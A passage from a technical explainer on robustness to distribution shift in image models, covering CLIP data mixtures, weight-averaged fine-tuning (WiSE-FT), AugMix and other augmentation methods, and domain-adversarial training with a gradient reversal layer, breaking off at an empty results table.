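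They trained small CLIP models on similarly sized mixtures of captioned photographs and the non-photographic styles of DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. For each style, they divided the classes into two groups and always tested on the second. The table shows the results for sketches when every mixture included photographs of all classes.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes |
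|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| The four other styles | 30.1% |
| Sketches of the first group of classes | 19.2% |
| The four other styles and sketches of the first group | 28.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9% |
| The four other styles and sketches of both groups | 44.3% |

Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although the model had seen hardly any sketches. This closed a little over two fifths of the gap to the model trained on sketches of the tested classes. It also qualifies the poor result for LAION-Natural, since a model can apply some of what it learns from paintings and clip art to sketches, though not enough to replace training on sketches.

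Surprisingly, adding sketches of some classes did not help with sketches of the others, and even lowered accuracy slightly (third and fourth rows). Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows a class from the first group, the model can learn to associate sketches with that group. The test offered all the classes as possible answers, so the model could label a sketch of a dog "cat" merely because it was a sketch.

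To check this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points in the mixture with all styles and by 7.9 points in the one with only photographs and sketches. Adding sketches of just a few classes to a training set could therefore make the classifier worse on the remaining ones. The experiments used low-accuracy models and 0.5 to 10 million base images, but the pattern held across three base datasets and several encoders.

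The failure on doodles was harder to fix. A model trained on all styles correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Kempf and colleagues first suspected that captions mentioning the style encouraged the model to keep doodles separate from other images. Training without such captions brought the final image vectors of doodles and other images closer together, but accuracy on doodles from the other classes fell to 0.7%. Inside the encoder, the model still processed doodles differently from other images. Methods that match features only at the last layer may have the same problem, because similar final vectors can come from different processing.

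Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same kinds of mixtures. These too became more robust as the number of styles grew, but they were consistently less robust than CLIP. The difference may come from the richer information in captions, which suggests that Fang and colleagues were too quick to rule out any direct benefit from language.

### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

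Many users fine-tune a pretrained model on labelled images of their own. This usually makes it more accurate on that kind of image and can make it less accurate on others. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured the loss in a large CLIP model and proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. It averages each weight of the original model, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

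θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

This is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. The table shows their accuracies in percent, with α = 0.5 in the last column.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
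| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8. Among the shifted sets, accuracy rose only on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. Averaging the weights kept the gain on ImageNet and more than restored the accuracy lost on the shifted sets, but it recovered only part of the consistency. The gap between ImageNet accuracy and mean accuracy on the shifted sets was 3.2 points for the original model, 17.6 after fine-tuning and 9.9 after averaging.

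The reason is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the class scores. Suppose that on a sketch of a dog, the original model scores "dog" 3 points above "cat", while the fine-tuned model scores "cat" 1 point above "dog". The average puts "dog" ahead by 1 point. On a photograph of a dog, the original might score "cat" 0.5 points higher and the fine-tuned model might score "dog" 4 points higher, so the average is again right. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in real models, with the original more confident under most shifts and the fine-tuned model more confident on ImageNet.

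No such identity holds when all the layers change. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights gives a useless network. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually stays close enough to them that accuracy remains high all along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. However, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that after fine-tuning on images with masked parts, values of α near the middle no longer worked best, possibly because the weights had moved too far.

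Standard accuracy is a poor indicator of how much fine-tuning damages robustness. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but accuracy under the distribution shifts differed by up to 8 points. Selecting the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy alone could therefore yield the less robust model. Training for longer carries a similar risk. In *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the evaluation loss began to rise while the training loss was still falling.

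*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that models pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images, can end up less robust than models pretrained on smaller, curated sets if the fine-tuning set is small. Fine-tuning may reduce robustness partly by making models rely less on shape. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models tend to classify by shape more than by texture, and that this tendency weakens after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The change could plausibly hurt accuracy on sketches, which have hardly any texture.

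Fine-tuning is much less of a trade-off where the web offers little relevant data. Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*, tested a small CLIP model on satellite images. Without fine-tuning, it classified 17.8% of images from the shifted test set correctly. Fine-tuning raised this to 55.6%, compared with 49.2% for a similar encoder without CLIP's pretraining. With only 3% of the training data, the scores were 37.9% and 24.3%. CLIP's pretraining was therefore a good starting point for satellite images, even though the model classified few of them correctly without fine-tuning. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose learning rates by accuracy on shifted data.

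### Naturally difficult images

Tu and colleagues compared 84 CLIP models with 127 others on ImageNet photographs labelled by what makes them unusual. At equal overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better on six of ten factors, including unusual colour, texture, shape and object size. They did worse when the object had an unusual pose or was only partly visible. Models trained on LAION handled unusual shapes better than models trained on OpenAI's original data, but handled unusual poses and backgrounds worse. Changing the training data can therefore improve one kind of robustness while weakening another.

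In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including newer encoders, on ImageNet-A, on objects with misleading words attached to them, and on generated pictures of animals. To make the animal pictures, they searched for image-generator prompts that produced pictures a classifier gets wrong, such as oddly coloured dogs stretching in fog. CLIP named only 38.3% of these animals correctly, with ten classes to choose from. SigLIP2, a newer family of contrastive models, did best in almost every test. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may be the reason, but SigLIP2 also uses a different loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

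Versions of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images to resist such attacks did unexpectedly worse than ordinary CLIP on other difficult images, scoring 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs with misleading words. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) offers a likely explanation. It replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP, one after another, with layers from a version fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet pictures. Accuracy on a separate set of flower photographs gradually fell as more layers were replaced, which suggests that the fine-tuning had fitted the model too closely to ImageNet, so that it lost some of what it had gained from pretraining.

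### What a further method has to beat

Any method added to a pretrained model has to improve on the robustness that the pretraining data already provided, so a fair evaluation compares it with the original model, ordinary fine-tuning, and an average of the original and fine-tuned weights. Suppose a new fine-tuning method brings the large CLIP model to an average of 73% on the five shifted sets. That is 4.4 points above ordinary fine-tuning (68.6%), but it is below the original model (73.4%) and the weight average (76.9%), which needs no training beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

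The differences between good methods are also small now. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) adapts CLIP to incoming images without labels and beats Bao and colleagues' method, Mint, by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four of the natural test sets. Gains this small are easily confused with the effect of a different pretraining set.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that making a pretrained model's features independent of the domain could also make the model forget useful features that it learned from many domains. It instead proposes keeping style information in the model and separating it from the classification.

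Sketches are a poor target for testing whether a method handles unseen styles if the encoder has already trained on millions of drawings. They would be a better test for an encoder trained only on LAION-Natural, which contains almost none. For an ordinary CLIP model, satellite images or the artificial distortions of LAION-C are better targets, because the web has far fewer images like them.

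## How image augmentation in training builds robustness

Most developers cannot change a model's pretraining data, but they can augment the images they train it on afterwards. The simpler method adds altered copies of the images with their original labels. The other method adds a consistency loss, a term that penalizes the model for giving different predictions for different versions of one image. This term needs no label because it compares the predictions only with each other.

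Training on a single kind of alteration helps little, because networks tend to memorize it. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which networks trained on some kinds of blur failed on others. Its method therefore varies the alterations at random and adds a consistency loss.

### Mixing operations and comparing predictions

For each training image x, AugMix builds three chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterizing the picture (reducing its number of colour levels). It applies each chain to x, takes a weighted average of the three results, and blends this average with the original:

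x_aug = m·x + (1 − m)·[w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x)].

The operations, their strengths, the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and m are all random. The weights sum to 1, and m lies between 0 and 1. A long chain on its own can make a picture unrecognizable, but the blend stays closer to the original. Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur and changes of brightness or contrast because ImageNet-C tests those.

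Running the procedure twice gives two altered copies. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the class probabilities that the network assigns to the original and the copies, M the average of the three, and y the correct class. The loss is

−ln p₀(y) + λ·JS, with JS = (1/3)·[KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖M) = Σₖ p(k) ln[p(k)/M(k)], measures how far p is from M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is the average of the three predictions' KL divergences from M. It is zero when all three predictions are identical and never exceeds ln 3, or about 1.10.

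Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a dog, but 0.6 and 0.3 for the two copies, with the rest going to "cat". The average for "dog" is 0.6. The three predictions' divergences from the average are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, so JS is 0.137. AugMix sets λ to 12, according to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which makes the penalty 1.64. The classification loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, so the penalty makes up nearly all of the total loss. If the copies had received 0.85 and 0.8 instead, the penalty would be 0.08. It would also be close to zero if the network confidently predicted "cat" for all three images, which is why the loss needs the classification term, which uses the label.

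Hendrycks and colleagues tested the components separately on a convolutional network. The table gives the network's error rates, in percent, on corrupted versions of the small CIFAR images.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain per image | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
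| Mixed chains and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Most of the improvement came from training on varied images with ordinary labels. The consistency loss lowered the error by another two to four points. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4. It also lowered the error on clean photographs from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6 baseline is worse than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for the same type of network, so the training recipe alone can shift this score by several points.

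### Augmentations that resemble the test

Training augmentations can closely resemble the test corruptions even when those corruptions are left out of training. For example, AugMix can average several shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks much like motion blur. AugMix cut the corruption error for motion blur from 84 to 66, but for snow only from 86 to 75.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much such resemblance matters. They described each image change t by its average effect on the features of a network trained with only standard augmentation:

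f(t) = average over images x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)],

where φ(x) is the network's feature for x. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They used the nearest sample because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero.

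Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic operations. Schemes closer to a corruption generally gave a lower error on it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and brightness was one of the exceptions.

They then built a second test set from ten corruptions that are very different from those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They chose the severities so that a network with standard training would do about equally badly on both sets. The table shows error rates in percent for ResNet-50.

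| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of operations) | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (distorted network representations) | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix give similar gains on ImageNet-C, 8.8 and 8.9 points. On a new set of corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, the gains shrink to 1.1 points for Patch Gaussian and 5.3 for AugMix. A broad mixture of operations like AugMix's is more likely to include something close to an unfamiliar corruption. But even AugMix barely reduced the error on inverse sparkles, from 76.7% to 76.4%. Models that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as more data or a different architecture, showed no consistent drop on the new set, so the smaller gains are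 not simply due to it being harder.

Natural shifts often differ even more from the training augmentations. Studies disagree on whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to real ones, and Mintun and colleagues suggest that it depends on how similar the two are. In the running example, training on artificially blurred photographs should help with out-of-focus pictures, but none of AugMix's operations turns a photograph of a dog into a pencil sketch. Style transfer, which repaints photographs in other styles, comes closer, but in a comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, adding repainted photographs to the ImageNet training set raised the error on clean images to 27.2%.

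### When an alteration changes the right answer

Augmentation assumes that the original label still fits the altered image. This assumption can fail even in plain classification. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose class may change if its colours change.

The problem is much more common with questions about images, as the benchmark results for flipped and colour-inverted pictures showed. *Self-Aug* (2025) gives further examples. Flipping a picture vertically reverses the answer to "Is the mirror above the TV?", and cropping can remove the trees that show a photograph was taken outdoors. Mirroring also makes printed words hard to read.

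A consistency loss can train a lasting fault into a model when an augmentation changes the correct answer. For example, if the loss penalizes different answers to "Is the dog left of the chair?" for a photograph and its mirror image, the model can avoid the penalty only by ignoring which side the dog is on.

*Pythia v0.1* (2018), which won a visual question answering competition, mirrored the training images and swapped "left" and "right" in the questions and answers. This keeps answers about position correct, but it would also turn "all right" into "all left", and it doesn't fix mirrored lettering. Accuracy rose from 68.49% to 69.24%, though the same step also added two datasets. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, avoided flips and rotations and instead altered images and questions in ways that preserve their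 meaning.

Another option is to train the model to identify the alteration. *SSL4RL* (2025) rewards a model for solving tasks that a program can generate from any image, such as recognizing a rotation. The rotation task trains the model to detect orientation, which augmentation with rotated copies trains it to ignore. The version trained on rotations scored 72.1% on mildly altered images, compared with 66.8% for the original model.

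### Varying the style in the text

*CLAP* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates content from style in CLIP by altering text instead of images, because changing "a photo of a dog" to "a sketch of a dog" takes one word, while changing the picture to match is hard. A program generated 480 prompts for each class by combining colours, sizes, image types and art styles, then altered them by deleting one of these attributes or changing the word order. A small network on top of CLIP's frozen text encoder is trained to bring each prompt's vector close to that of its altered version and keep it away from those of other prompts. Because CLIP places images and texts in the same space, the network can also process image vectors, although it was trained only on text.

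For comparison, Cai and colleagues trained the same kind of network on computer-generated images with random crops and colour distortions. The table gives percentage accuracy on four multi-domain datasets, with only the class name as the prompt.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.7 | 76.4 | 79.8 | 57.8 |
| CLIP with image augmentation | 96.5 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 51.5 |
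| CLAP | 97.2 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 58.7 |

Image augmentation lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on DomainNet, which includes sketches and doodles. The generated training images may have contributed to the drop, but the result is consistent with the view that crops and colour changes are a poor substitute for changes of style. CLAP improved accuracy on all four collections, though a better prompt gives much of the same benefit. CLAP averages 79.9% with bare class names, while unmodified CLIP averages 79.7% with "a photo of a" before the class name. When both use that prompt, CLAP is 0.9 points more accurate.

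### Denoising visual tokens

Shared corrections repair little of the damage to a generative model's visual tokens. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, train the language model itself to reconstruct damaged tokens. During training, they corrupt about 12% of the visual tokens after the connector. A tenth of all tokens receive random noise,

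z̃ = (1 − τ)z + τε,

where z is the token, ε is Gaussian noise and τ is a random number up to 0.15. Another 2% give way to a learned placeholder. Noise goes mainly to prominent patches and placeholders to less prominent ones, because a language model that reads the tokens in order cannot use later patches to fill a gap.

A small decoder takes the vector at each corrupted position from halfway through the language model and predicts the image encoder's clean feature for that patch. The loss penalizes the distance between the prediction and the clean feature. Two further terms preserve the similarities between patches and keep the predictions for different patches distinct. The developer discards the decoder after training, so the model runs at its original speed.

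Parikh and colleagues compared models trained with and without denoising on images with ImageNet-C-style corruptions. Severe noise lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on GQA questions by 4.5 points without denoising and 3.1 with it. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, denoising raised the average over the ten benchmarks scored out of 100 by 1.8 points on clean images and 2.9 points under severe noise, so most of the gain is a general improvement. Severe noise still lowered this model's average by 25.7 points, compared with 26.8 without denoising, and on one benchmark the loss from severe blur grew from 19.3 to 19.8 points.

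### Other uses of damaged images in multimodal training

Simply fine-tuning a vision-language model on damaged pictures can make it less robust. In *VisMoDAI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn against applying corruptions indiscriminately to a whole dataset. In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on pictures with simulated faults such as blur, compression and watermarks. Its score on R-Bench, a test with realistic image damage, fell from 0.485 to 0.447. Its captions got much worse, so training on short answers may be part of the cause.

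Their full method has the model name the type and strength of the damage, and describe its effect on the content, before it answers. This raised the score to 0.502. On another benchmark, MMStar, the same method raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.9% on clean images, but only from 48.7% to 49.5% on heavily damaged ones, so the gap between the two grew from 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points.

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) added noise to pictures during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model saw a noisy picture in six of the 12 attempts at each question, but the update treated every attempt as a response to the clean picture. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 56.3% to 58.5%. The test pictures were not artificially corrupted, so this is evidence of better reasoning more than of robustness.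 Ordinary augmentation, in which the update paired each noisy attempt with its noisy picture, brought no meaningful gain. Cropping and rotation removed information that the questions depended on, and training broke down.

Liu and colleagues reduced the noise gradually because constant noise made training unstable. *STRONG-VLA* (2026), a method for models that control robots, also ends with clean data, but it first trains on increasingly severe disturbances. It fine-tunes on clean inputs in a separate stage, on the grounds that the two stages have conflicting goals.

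Consistency losses are also used to train generative models. *CrystaL* (2026) runs a model on an intact and a corrupted version of the image and penalizes KL(p_intact‖p_corrupted), averaged over the tokens of the answer. It uses the prediction for the intact version as the reference, whereas AugMix compares the predictions for all versions with their average. A second term penalizes differences in the model's internal attention between the two runs, since the model can reach the same answer in different ways.

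### Matching pairs and matching distributions

A consistency loss compares each image with an altered copy of itself, so it suits changes that a program can make. A set of training photographs doesn't normally come with a pencil sketch of each one. Domain-adversarial training doesn't need these pairs, because it only requires the features of the photographs, as a group, to match those of the sketches.

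Domain-adversarial training imposes a weaker constraint than a consistency loss, because it matches the features of clean and blurred images as groups rather than pair by pair. Suppose each image's feature is a single number, and the classifier answers "dog" below 2 and "cat" above. A dog photograph has the feature 1 and a cat photograph has 3. After blurring, the dog has 3 and the cat has 1. Both groups contain the same two values, so no discriminator can separate blurred from clean, yet the classifier mislabels both blurred photographs. A consistency loss would penalize both pairs. If every blurred copy kept the feature of its original, the groups would match automatically.

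Augmentation types can also serve as domain labels. A program could blur a third of the photographs, add noise to another third and leave the rest unchanged, and the discriminator would learn to predict the treatment from the features. The labels need no manual annotation, because the program can record the treatment it applies to each picture. If it assigns treatments at random, each group will have about the same proportion of dogs and cats, whereas photographs and sketches collected from different sources may not. AugMix's blends would be harder to use as domains because nearly every picture receives a different treatment, but the program could group them by strength or by the operation with the largest weight.

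Domains created by augmentation cover only the changes the program applies, so features that hide blur and noise may still reveal that an image is a sketch. The program can also keep the original of every altered picture, so the stricter method of comparing each pair takes little extra effort. The case for a discriminator is stronger when the second domain consists of real sketches, which have no matching photographs.

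## How domain-adversarial training works

The idea of matching the features of photographs and sketches as groups comes from a theorem that bounds how much a classifier's error can rise in a new domain.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem for classifiers with two possible answers, such as "dog" and "cat". Let p be the source domain (photographs) and q the target domain (sketches). A classifier h has error rates err_p(h) and err_q(h) in the two domains, and H is the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Every h in H satisfies

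err_q(h) ≤ err_p(h) + ½ d(p, q) + J.

Ordinary training reduces the source error, err_p(h). The distance d(p, q) depends on the images but not their labels. J is the lowest total error, err_p + err_q, that any single classifier in H achieves. If J is large, no classifier in H works well in both domains, so one that works well on photographs may work badly on sketches. Nobody can measure J from unlabelled sketches, and training that changes the features can also change it.

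The distance compares how often two classifiers disagree in each domain:

d(p, q) = 2 sup |P_p[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − P_q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|,

where sup means the largest value over all pairs h, h′ in H. Ben-David and colleagues call this the HΔH-divergence. It makes the proof short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves J.

- On sketches, h can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree, so err_q(h) ≤ err_q(h*) + P_q[h ≠ h*].
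- By the definition of d, P_q[h ≠ h*] ≤ P_p[h ≠ h*] + ½ d(p, q).
- On photographs, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them errs, so P_p[h ≠ h*] ≤ err_p(h) + err_p(h*).

Combining the three inequalities gives the bound, because err_p(h*) + err_q(h*) = J.

If a classifier errs on 5% of photographs, J is 4%, and the distance is 0.2, then its error on sketches is at most 5 + 10 + 4 = 19%. With a distance of 1.8, the bound is 99%, which is useless. Large distances are common. When Ben-David and colleagues applied their theory to product reviews, the distance alone was well above one half, the error of random guessing, for two of the source domains. The theorem gives a reason to reduce the distance, but it rarely guarantees a useful accuracy.

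### Measuring the distance with a classifier

A simpler relative of this distance, the H-divergence, uses one classifier at a time:

d_H(p, q) = 2 sup |P_p[h(x) = 1] − P_q[h(x) = 1]|.

Here h is a domain detector that outputs 1 for "sketch". Suppose the best detector in H outputs 1 for 95% of sketches and 5% of photographs. The H-divergence is twice the difference between these rates, or 1.8. A large divergence means that some classifier in H can tell the domains apart. The HΔH-divergence is the same quantity computed over detectors that output 1 wherever two classifiers in H disagree.

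The link to the detector's error rate is exact. With equally many images from each domain, the error is

ε = ½ (P_p[h = 1] + 1 − P_q[h = 1]),

so P_q[h = 1] − P_p[h = 1] = 1 − 2ε. Researchers can thus estimate the divergence by training a classifier on part of the images, measuring its error ε on the rest, and computing the proxy distance 2(1 − 2ε). An error of 0.5, the same as guessing, gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.05 gives 1.8, and perfect separation gives 2.

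The proxy distance can be too low because the trained classifier may not be the best one in H. Finding the best one is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. A small proxy distance may therefore mean either that the domains are similar or that the classifier is weak.

A small distance also doesn't guarantee good accuracy. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program to label parts of speech in financial news, then tested it on biomedical abstracts.

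| Features | Proxy distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Original word features | 1.80 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Learned projection to 200 numbers | 0.21 | 21.6% |

The random projection removed the difference between the domains along with much of the information needed for the task. The learned projection kept more of that information.

Adaptation can also succeed without a small distance between the domains. Ganin and colleagues examined an older method for product reviews that learns features by reconstructing damaged inputs. They found that it helped with adaptation even though its features had larger proxy distances than the raw data, and they remark that this seems to contradict the theory. The theorem allows this because the error can be small even when its upper limit is large.

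### The network and its objective

*Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) applied the theory to a network with one hidden layer, and *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) applied it to deep networks. The two groups then combined their work in the longer paper by Ganin and colleagues. The method became known as DANN, from the initials of the first paper's title.

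A DANN adds a domain discriminator D to an ordinary classifier made up of a feature extractor φ and a label predictor w. D takes the same feature as w and gives the probability that the image comes from the target domain. In most of the image experiments, D had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. D is needed only during training, so the finished model w ∘ φ runs as fast as the ordinary classifier.

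Training uses two losses. The label loss L_y is the average of −ln w_y(φ(x)) over the labelled photographs, where w_y is the probability of the correct class. The domain loss is

L_d = average over photographs of −ln(1 − D(φ(x))) + average over sketches of −ln D(φ(x)).

With θ_φ, θ_w and θ_D for the weights of the three parts, the objective is

E(θ_φ, θ_w, θ_D) = L_y(θ_φ, θ_w) − λ L_d(θ_φ, θ_D).

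The solution is a saddle point of E, where θ_φ and θ_w minimize E with the discriminator fixed, and θ_D maximizes E with the features fixed. Because L_d enters E with a minus sign, maximizing E over θ_D makes the discriminator as accurate as possible. The feature extractor has to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the label loss, φ could give every image the same feature, which would prevent any discriminator from distinguishing the domains but be useless for identifying animals.

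At each step, with learning rate μ, the weights change as follows:

θ_φ ← θ_φ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_φ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_φ)

θ_w ← θ_w − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_w

θ_D ← θ_D − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_D

The second and third lines are ordinary gradient descent, and the first is unusual only in the minus sign before λ. With a plus sign, the feature extractor would help the discriminator and push the domains further apart.

### The gradient reversal layer

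Standard training software minimizes a single loss for all the weights, but φ must be trained to increase L_d while D is trained to decrease it. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer R between φ and D. On the forward pass, the layer returns its input unchanged, so R(f) = f. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. No mathematical function has both properties, since the derivative of R(f) = f is 1, not −λ, so the code has to define the backward pass separately. The layer has no weights.

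One training step then looks like this:

```
x_s, y_s = batch of labelled source images
x_t      = equally large batch of unlabelled target images

f_s = φ(x_s)
f_t = φ(x_t)

L_y = mean(-log w(f_s)[y_s])
L_d = mean(-log(1 - D(R(f_s)))) + mean(-log D(R(f_t)))

compute gradients of L_y + L_d by backpropagation
change all weights by one step of gradient descent
```

The code adds the two losses because the gradient reversal layer already supplies the minus sign. With a second minus sign, the discriminator would learn wrong answers and the features would make the domains easier to separate. One formula in the longer paper by Ganin and colleagues mistakenly includes this second minus sign, but Ganin and Lempitsky give the correct version.

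An alternative is to train the discriminator until it stops improving, then train the rest of the network, and repeat. Ajakan and colleagues considered this but found that updating both at once in small steps worked well. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), which trains two label predictors against the feature extractor, reports a similar result. Its original procedure had three training steps and a setting for how often to update the extractor. Using a gradient reversal layer reduced this to one step, with about the same accuracy in labelling the parts of street scenes.

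### One update by hand

A tiny network shows how the reversal affects different weights. Suppose two numbers describe each image: its shape, which is 1 for a dog, and its colour, which is 1 for a photograph and −1 for a sketch. The feature extractor computes

f = a × shape + b × colour, with a = b = 0.5.

A labelled photograph of a dog has the feature 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while an unlabelled sketch of a dog has the feature 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

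The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The label predictor gives "dog" the probability σ(f), which is 0.731 for the photograph. The discriminator gives "sketch" the probability σ(0.5 − f), which is 0.378 for the photograph and 0.622 for the sketch. It classifies both images correctly, but gives the correct domain a probability of only 0.622 in each case.

The gradient of the label loss with respect to the photograph's feature is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. For the domain loss, the gradient is −0.378 with respect to the photograph's feature and +0.378 with respect to the sketch's. To get the gradients for a and b, multiply these numbers by the image's shape or colour and add up the results. For the domain loss,

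∂L_d/∂a = −0.378 × 1 + 0.378 × 1 = 0

∂L_d/∂b = −0.378 × 1 + 0.378 × (−1) = −0.755 (before rounding the factors).

The table gives the result of one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Weight | Before | Gradient of L_y | Gradient of L_d | After, λ = 0 | After, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (shape) | 0.5 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| b (colour) | 0.5 | −0.269 | −0.755 | 0.527 | 0.451 |

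Ordinary training (λ = 0) raises both weights, because the only labelled dog in the batch has both colour and the right shape. The reversed gradient lowers the colour weight and does not change the shape weight. The gap between the two features, which is 2b, shrinks from 1 to 0.90. In the same step, the discriminator's factor for f changes from −1 to −1.04, which makes it slightly more sensitive to the remaining gap.

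The colour weight falls only if λ is above 0.269/0.755 = 0.36. Below that value, the label loss has the stronger effect and the colour weight still grows.

### Why the weight λ starts at zero

Early in training, the discriminator's gradient is mostly noise. Suppose the discriminator in the example starts with random weights that give "sketch" the probability σ(f), which gets the direction wrong. The gradient of L_d with respect to b is then +1.23, and reversing it raises b from 0.5 to 0.65, which moves the domains further apart.

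Ganin and colleagues therefore increase λ during training according to

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. This gives λ = 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. The discriminator itself always learns at full strength, so it has time to improve before its gradient has much effect on the features. They did not tune the constant 10.

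Choosing such settings is difficult without target labels. For the experiments on product reviews, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a classifier on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then used it to label the target data. Next, they trained a second classifier on the target data with these predicted labels and the source data without its labels, and measured its error on held-out source examples. They chose the settings with the lowest error. If the first classifier labels the target data badly, the second has poor training data and should do worse on the source.

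### The original experiments

In a test with artificial data, the source consisted of points in two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified part of the target, while the domain-adversarial version classified every point correctly. Many of the ordinary network's hidden units had captured the rotation, and domain-adversarial training removed most of these.

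The image experiments used small convolutional networks for digits and traffic signs. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M contains the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. GTSRB contains real traffic signs in 43 classes. Office contains pictures of objects in 31 categories from three sources (Amazon, a DSLR camera and a webcam). For Office, Ganin and colleagues started from a version of AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy on the target domain.

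| Source and target | Source only | Adapted | Trained on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
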